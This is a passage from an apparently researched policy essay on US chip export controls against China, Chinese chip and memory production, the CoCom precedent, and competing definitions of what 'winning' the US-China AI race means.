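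The two restrictions came within a few months of each other, so it will be hard to say which one caused a delay. Chan suggests looking at which kind of release is delayed. Copied answers are most useful in the later stages of training, which produce updates to existing models, while rented chips matter most for the enormous first stage that a new flagship needs. If updates slow down while new flagships arrive on time, the labs were relying more on copying than on rented chips.

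### Making chips without the best machines

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, could process about 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, a figure it calls conservative. It projects 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year.

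Quality is harder to increase. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes each fine layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances to ruin the wafer. SMIC does not publish the yield of these lines, the share of chips that work. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the equipment controls have kept the company stuck at 7 nanometres, while TSMC has moved on to newer generations.

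Memory now limits Chinese AI more than processors do, because of the 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a type that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei put Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. For the rest, it relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

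Huawei will probably make about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu together about 1 million, and Cambricon 300,000. About 1 million of the chips in China's supply come from factories abroad. The November rule also restricts this foreign supply, because factories abroad can no longer certify for themselves that a Chinese customer's chips need no licence. TSMC and Samsung have since paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

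Chinese chipmakers are gaining share in their home market, which both governments have largely closed to Nvidia, but they are falling further behind the rest of the world. Huawei had a fifth of China's market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of that market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But Huawei's best chip does about half as much as an Nvidia H100, and Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4% of the compute that Nvidia's do. Without foreign memory, that figure could drop to around 1% by 2028.

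### Whether the controls backfired

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who couldn't buy elsewhere, which no subsidy could have done. Jake Sullivan replies that self-sufficiency was already Beijing's priority, so China would have built the chip factories anyway.

Government spending mostly supports Sullivan. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban, with about 139 billion yuan. The second phase, in 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan, and the third, in 2024, raised 344 billion. Because the economy was also growing, the fund rose less as a share of a year's national output, from about 0.2% in each of the first two phases to about 0.25% in the third. On this measure, the ZTE and Huawei cases made no difference, and the 2022 controls were followed by a moderate increase. The fund is only a rough guide to China's total spending, which also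 includes local government money, tax breaks and private investment.

The critics have a stronger case on demand for Chinese chips. Chinese companies that avoided domestic chips before 2018 now plan to use many more of them. Alibaba expects to train more of its models on its own chips, and Tencent is likely to spend much more on Chinese processors in 2027. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. These orders give Huawei money and, more importantly, demanding customers who find faults in its hardware and software. If V5 succeeds, it will be the best evidence so far that Chinese chips can train a frontier model from scratch.

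But top Chinese labs kept using Nvidia chips for their flagship models as long as they could get them. Beijing has refused most H200s, which suggests that Huang's plan to keep the labs dependent on American chips would no longer work. It might have worked in 2021, before the controls strengthened Beijing's resolve.

The two kinds of export control have opposing effects on China's chip industry. Refusing to sell China chips raises demand for Chinese ones, while refusing to sell it lithography machines and memory limits how many good chips it can make. So far the limits on supply have mattered more, which is why Huawei can sell every chip it makes and still provide so little compute. Banning chip sales while keeping equipment controls loose would be the most likely to backfire.

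### The experience of CoCom

The longest-running precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the allied export control system of the Cold War. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw three lessons from it. The list of controlled goods tends to grow, which makes the rules harder to enforce. The target country gets much of the technology anyway. And allies quarrel, particularly when Washington punishes their companies for breaking American rules.

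In 1987, American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced, quiet propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the milling equipment to make them, in breach of CoCom's rules.

CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from being a dangerous military rival for forty years, but it may have kept the West further ahead. A Pentagon official responsible for the controls estimated in 1978 that those on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, and a leading historian of Soviet technology imports thought CoCom was "probably" an important constraint. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy, which made poor use even of the technology it obtained. They expect less from the controls on China, because Chinese companies are good at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it.

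DeepSeek illustrates that difference well. But the supply of advanced chips is also much more concentrated than the supply of Cold War machine tools was. A Soviet buyer refused by one manufacturer could try several others, whereas ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The propeller case also suggests that leaks of manufacturing equipment matter most. A smuggled AI chip is out of date within a few years, and access to a rented one ends with the contract, but a machine tool keeps making parts, and its owner can learn from it how to build another.

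### Three answers of unequal strength

The best-supported effect of the controls is that they reduced China's computing power. Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for the best chips and train models abroad rather than at home. Nobody can say how large the reduction is, because estimates of how many chips China has differ by more than a million, and how many it would have had without the controls can only be guessed. The loss was probably small until US officials tightened the limits in October 2023 and has grown since.

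The controls have probably also slowed Chinese models, but only by months. By IFP's rule of thumb, even halving compute causes a delay of only about three months, and Chinese labs made up some of that by copying, renting and smuggling. Their next few flagship releases will reveal more about the controls' effect than DeepSeek did, because the labs must now do without much of that help.

The controls seem to have changed who buys Chinese chips more than how much the state spends on making them. They have also kept SMIC and CXMT from making chips as good as their foreign rivals'. Up to 2026, the controls have held China's chip industry back more than they have encouraged it. But they have also given Chinese toolmakers a strong reason to try to build the machines that ASML can't sell to China, and the balance could change if the toolmakers succeed.

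## What would count as winning

The chip controls are harder to judge because Washington has not decided what it wants them to help it win. Officials and scholars have argued about that since at least 2019. In late 2026 the United States was ahead of China by some definitions of winning and behind by others.

### From coexistence to "whoever wins AI wins"

By 2019 most people in Washington agreed that the country was in a "strategic competition" with China. In *Competition Without Catastrophe*, Sullivan and Campbell (2019) wrote that the phrase reflected "uncertainty about what that competition is over and what it means to win". They warned that without a clear aim, the United States would drift into competing for its own sake and then into a cycle of confrontation. Both later took senior posts under Biden, Campbell eventually as deputy secretary of state.

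Their own answer, quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry*, was a "steady state of clear-eyed coexistence" on terms favourable to the United States. They did not expect the rivalry to end as neatly as the Cold War had. A government that accepts this view gives up on final victory but must still decide which interests to protect.

The question was still open five years later, when *Defining Success* (Blanchette and McElwee, 2024) collected essays by more than 20 scholars on whether China policy needs an "end state", a specific picture of how the rivalry finishes. Hal Brands of Johns Hopkins University thought it did, because Americans can't judge their progress without knowing their goal. He saw two possible endings. Chinese leaders, perhaps after Xi, might conclude that challenging the United States was not worth it, or China might lose the power or the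 kind of government that made it a rival. Brands found the second more realistic, but he admitted that few American allies would welcome a policy of seeking it, and that a Communist Party afraid of losing control might become more aggressive.

Rush Doshi, who had worked on China in Biden's White House, considered the ways great-power rivalries have ended: war, a grand bargain, the collapse of one side, or a mutual decision to stop. He found none that Washington could sensibly plan for. If Washington named China's collapse as its goal, Beijing would see every American action as part of a plot to bring down the Party. Doshi preferred a steady state that officials defined in enough detail to guide policy.

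Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that voters would make great sacrifices for a competition with no end. He pointed out that Biden and Kamala Harris kept promising to win, whatever their advisers wrote in policy papers. As a compromise, he proposed competing steadily while Xi remains in power, possibly for another 10 to 20 years, and then trying for something better.

David Feith proposed a plainer test in CNAS's *The China ‘End State’ Question* (2023). He wrote that the United States will have succeeded when Beijing can no longer confidently or credibly pursue global primacy. That test at least describes an outcome, but it depends on the confidence of Chinese leaders, which nobody can measure and which could return. In *Concrete Goals and Strategic Bargaining with China*, Shirk (2024) argued for specific goals because they would give Beijing a reason to behave more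 responsibly. Her point also applies to export controls, since China can offer a useful concession only if it knows what Washington wants.

The second Trump administration borrowed the language of sport when it named its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". The plan mainly proposed removing barriers to innovation, according to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026). On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. When reporters asked Trump about this the next day, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Later that month he said the race would have a winner and a loser and perhaps no second place, according to the Russian news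 agency Prime, but he did not explain what winning would involve.

Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group wrote in Foreign Affairs that governments and companies were racing for supremacy in AI, although none had a clear vision of what "winning" looks like.

### Six definitions

Winning has many definitions. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into the armed forces, one to bring it into the economy and one to shape the technology that other countries use. Six definitions matter most for policy.

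| Winning means having | A government would | Leader in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The best model | Help its frontier labs and stop rivals copying them | United States, by about three months to over a year |
| The most compute | Build power plants and data centres, and withhold chips | United States, by about seven to one |
| The widest diffusion | Train workers and help ordinary companies adopt AI | Unclear, with China ahead in some uses |
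| The most users worldwide | Promote cheap or free models and finance sales abroad | China in use of open models, United States in revenue |
| Control of chokepoints | Protect its own and find substitutes for its rival's | Each country has several |
| Deterrence of war | Build up defences, strengthen alliances and keep talking to its rival | Neither, since both gain from peace |

Some of these policies work against each other. A government that wants the most compute will refuse to sell chips to its rival, but one that wants the most users may sell them, as Nvidia urged Washington to do. A company that keeps its best model secret protects its lead but loses users to a competitor that publishes its own. "Winning AI" therefore can't guide policy until someone says which of these goals comes first.

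### How far behind is the best Chinese model?

American companies' models score highest on nearly every broad test, but estimates of their lead vary widely. Many of these estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days these models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports an estimate by Mozilla based on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

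The American and British governments both run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated two Chinese models, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes results from Britain's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range for the whole history of open models.

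| Source | Date | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months, for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
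| Interconnects | 2026 | 6 to 18 months |

One reason for the spread is the choice of test. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not for one they have never seen. The gap also varies by skill. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind at hacking. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, briefly ranked third in the world in July. But when British and American testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

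The scoring can change too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, three behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Five weeks later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Kimi trailed the newer Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points, 47 to 65. Better American models explain part of the wider gap, but Kimi's own score had also dropped by eight points, apparently because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

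A gap in months also describes the past. If a Chinese model released today matches an American one from three months ago, this method puts China three months behind, even if the Americans released something far better yesterday. It doesn't measure how long China will take to match the new model, and limits on copying and on renting chips may have lengthened that time. Tom's Hardware wrote in November that the gap could reach nine months.

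Most of these figures have two further problems. Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, since Amazon publishes an open model and Alibaba keeps its largest Qwen 4 model closed. The tests also miss models that companies have built but not released.

The way people express the gap affects how alarming it sounds. China's leading models were within about 3% of American ones in October, the smallest gap on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. An eight-month lead sounds more comfortable than a 3% lead, though both can describe the same two models.

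For some dangers, a model's abilities matter more than its rank. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model behind the frontier, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. A longer American lead would help defenders find security flaws first, but it would not make GLM 5.3 less capable.

### Compute, users and chokepoints

The American lead in compute is clearer. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, wrote that American companies had about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. The Institute for Progress estimated a 16-fold lead, but it compared only AI labs. Compute is a means to something else, though, and a country with seven times as many chips as its rival could use them badly.

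China does best when leadership is measured by how many developers use its open models. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*, and its 153.6 million downloads in February exceeded those of the next eight competitors combined. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August were Chinese. But closed models, most of them American, accounted for 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025.

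These figures suggest that developers choose Chinese models when price matters and American ones when they will pay for quality. They are weak evidence of what the general public uses, because one company's servers may download the same model many times, and most people use AI through an app rather than OpenRouter. Mozilla, which collected the marketplace figures, campaigns for open models.

Each side controls some chokepoints. The United States and its allies dominate advanced chips and the machines that make them. China controls about 80% of several important parts of the supply chain for humanoid robots, including rare-earth magnets, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Sullivan also counts batteries and the ingredients for medicines among China's chokepoints, and says China makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries. The importance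 of a chokepoint depends on how much harm it could do and how soon the other side could replace the supplier, so simply counting them would be misleading.

Deterrence is the hardest of the six definitions to judge, because it succeeds when nothing happens. If China never invades Taiwan, American defences may have prevented a war, or Beijing may never have intended one. *Coercive Deterrence*, an article from the US Army War College, cites the strategist Colin Gray, who proposed in 2002 to treat victory as a matter of degree, with "strategic advantage" and "strategic success" between triumph and defeat. Deterrence is also the definition that both countries can most easily satisfy together, because avoiding a war keeps both at peace.

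### Ding's case for diffusion, and what China says it wants

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a military, has mattered more than invention in deciding which countries become powerful. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook its rivals because it spread machine-based manufacturing through far more industries. It could do so because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

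Sullivan accepts Ding's argument. He says the Soviet Union failed at diffusion during the Cold War while the United States succeeded. A government that agreed would worry less about who releases the best model in a given month. It would spend more on technical colleges and on helping hospitals, factories and small firms use models that already exist.

The main doubt about Ding's argument is whether AI will spread as earlier technologies did. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI can soon do much of the work of adapting itself to new tasks, adoption could be far quicker, and the country with the best AI might also spread it fastest. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, the contest could be over before diffusion matters. Ding's historical argument is more persuasive if AI progress remains gradual.

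China's official goals are closer to Ding's view than to Trump's. In August 2025 its State Council published the "AI Plus" policy, which sets targets of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council wants China to be an "intelligent society" by 2035. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan endorsed AI Plus and also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software.

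The AI Plus targets are not zero-sum, because China can reach 90% whatever Americans do. The chip targets are different, because if China can make everything it needs, Washington loses a means of coercion. Sullivan believes Beijing wants the world to depend on China while China depends on nobody, and that Beijing has decided it can achieve this without leading in every frontier technology. China also still has its 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which raises the same question of what leading means. Beijing has published more numerical targets than Washington, but they describe what it wants to do at home, not how the contest would end.

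It isn't clear who leads in diffusion. American companies have made many of the biggest advances in robotics, but Chinese ones are ahead in putting humanoid robots to commercial use, according to The Straits Times. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. Official statistics are hard to compare because the US Census Bureau asks companies whether they use AI, while China's target also covers smart devices.

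Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole country. A target of 90% shows what officials want, and local officials under pressure to meet it may use loose criteria when they count.

### Why no lead is ever enough

Amodei's proposal to slow down shows why the lack of a definition matters. He argued that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, since China would otherwise overtake them, so he also wanted to make that lead as large as possible. By the estimates above, the lead could allow a delay of between three months and a year and a half.

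Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, heard similar arguments on a visit to Washington. Several people said the United States needed a bigger lead before it could feel comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?" nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

Without an agreed threshold for winning, any result can be a reason to go faster. When Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States must not slow itself down with excessive regulation. By mid-September Kimi had fallen from third place to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Trump then refused to slow down because the United States was ahead and he wanted it to stay ahead.

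Having several measures makes the problem worse, because both governments can believe they are losing if each is behind on at least one. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of leading on each of the six measures, and the results are independent. Its chance of leading on all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. China's chance of leading on all six is close to zero. So about 74% of the time, each country is behind on something. In reality the measures are connected, since compute helps a country build better models, so one country is more likely to lead on all six than this example suggests.

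Losses also look more serious when nobody has defined defeat. A football team that concedes a goal knows how many minutes are left and how many goals it needs. When DeepSeek released R1, or when China restricted rare earths, American officials had no such way to tell a setback from the start of defeat. In his remark about second place, Trump removed that distinction by treating every result except first as defeat.

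Qian considers this anxiety largely psychological and thinks much of the evidence for a Chinese lead is weak. China's abundant electricity can't make up for missing chips, and of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. But officials have a rational reason to want a margin, because they can't see China's unreleased models and may not learn of a theft until later. That justifies a larger lead than the tests alone would suggest, although it doesn't explain why nobody will name a figure.

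### The Cold War had no finish line either

One could object that the United States never set a date or a measure for winning the Cold War, yet it and the Soviet Union avoided a nuclear war for more than forty years. Doshi's steady state depends partly on the idea that a government can manage a rivalry without knowing how it will end.

American officials did have an outcome in mind, however. According to Brands, the diplomat George Kennan and others argued by 1947 that if the United States stopped Soviet expansion, the Soviet system would eventually collapse or become less threatening. Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the House committee on China, makes the same contrast in a Hudson Institute essay, complaining that the new cold war "has begun without an end in mind". He cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who found an implicit agreement on the purposes of containment that lasted for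 decades, even though Americans argued bitterly about the policy and the Republican platform of 1952 rejected it as "futile and immoral".

Doshi replies that only half of Kennan's formula describes an end. A milder Soviet Union would still have been a rival, so Kennan too was partly proposing a steady state. That is fair, but Kennan's aim allowed officials to wait, which "winning AI" does not. Because they believed that time was on their side, they did not need to be ahead of Moscow in everything each year.

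The United States and the Soviet Union also managed the Cold War badly at first. In the early 1950s the Eisenhower administration considered preventive war. President Kennedy called for a "world safe for diversity", in which the two systems could coexist, only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, as The National Interest's *Could the United States and China be Rivalry Partners?* recounts. Within a year of the crisis the two governments had set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. In 1972 they agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers, which was possible because each could count the other's. But they kept adding warheads, and in the 1980s they had more than 60,000 between them.

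The objection is therefore partly right. A rivalry can stay short of war without an agreed finish, but the Cold War offers little support for the idea that governments will then decide they have enough. The belief that waiting was an advantage helped, as did limits on things both sides could count. Neither condition holds in AI today, because many officials believe the next few years will be decisive, and inspectors can't count algorithms.

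### Sullivan's four areas of high ground

In 2026 Sullivan returned to the question he had asked with Campbell seven years earlier, writing that the contest "has no end date" and that no single moment of triumph will settle it. He says the United States will have failed if it pulls ahead of China by some relative measure without making its own people safer or giving them more opportunity.

He wants the country to hold four areas of "high ground", by which he means lasting structural advantages:

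- an industrial base that both invents and manufactures advanced technology, with supplies from several countries
- a military that adopts new technology fast enough to deter a war, above all over Taiwan
- a global digital system built mainly on American technology and democratic standards
- a stable relationship with China that allows cooperation on shared dangers

This is a better definition than "whoever wins AI wins" because much of it doesn't require China to lose. Both countries would gain from avoiding a war or containing a dangerous AI system. Sullivan wants diverse suppliers but not complete self-sufficiency. He recommends the historian Chris Miller's criteria for deciding which industries deserve special protection, such as whether a country could rebuild the industry quickly in a crisis.

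The definition still leaves out how much advantage would be enough. Sullivan says that high ground should produce measurable results but gives no figures for the share of chips the United States should make or the size of the lead it needs. He wants to establish every form of advantage at once, across computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He concludes, "There is no party or faction whose goals are not on this agenda." Including everyone's goals may help him build support, but it does little to help officials choose between them.

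Parts of Sullivan's plan are also hard to reconcile with the stability he wants. Beijing could tolerate a stronger American industrial base, but it would find it harder to accept a world that runs on American technology, because each country that adopts the American system is likely to buy less of the Chinese one. Sullivan argues that greater strength will give Washington more leverage to negotiate agreements on risk. The same argument was part of the case for the chip controls, which Beijing took as evidence that Washington wanted to hold it back.

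One defence of Sullivan's vagueness is that nobody knows how AI will develop. In another 2026 essay, which the Mexican university UDLAP summarises, he and Tal Feldman recommend choosing a most likely future and then testing policies against more dangerous ones. A fixed target could be wrong within a year. But officials could set a provisional figure and revise it, as they already do with the performance limits on chips.

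### Kahl's two unequal AI powers

Kahl offers a forecast instead of a goal. He expects neither country to win outright and thinks the most likely outcome is an unequal division, which he calls asymmetric bipolarity. American companies would keep the best models, the most compute and the most valuable services. Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper AI around the world and lead in using it in robots, vehicles and factories. A lead in one area would not automatically bring a lead in the others, so the United States would have to prepare for a long competition and work with China on shared dangers.

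The scores in late 2026 fit the forecast of two unequal powers fairly well, but partly because almost any result short of total victory would fit it. The forecast doesn't include how unequal the powers will be, which is what a government most wants to know.

Events have also weakened one reason to expect a divided outcome. Kahl, writing in January 2026, soon after Trump had agreed to sell China H200 chips, thought that decision made such an outcome even more likely. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, and in November Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad. If Chinese models fall further behind as a result, low prices may not be enough to keep their users.

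Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would object that the split Kahl describes can't last. Better models could design better robots and factories, so the American lead would spread into the areas where China is strong. China could reply that it makes the magnets and motors, and that a design is of little use to a country that can't build it. The outcome depends on whether intelligence or manufacturing turns out to be scarcer, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell.

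A division also might not calm either government, since each would probably keep trying to end its dependence on the other. Dan Wang, whose letter the Lowy Institute quotes, prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which has no finish line or medal. He thinks the United States should generate more power, revive its manufacturing and learn to use AI well at work. Most of that would make Americans better off even if China did the same.
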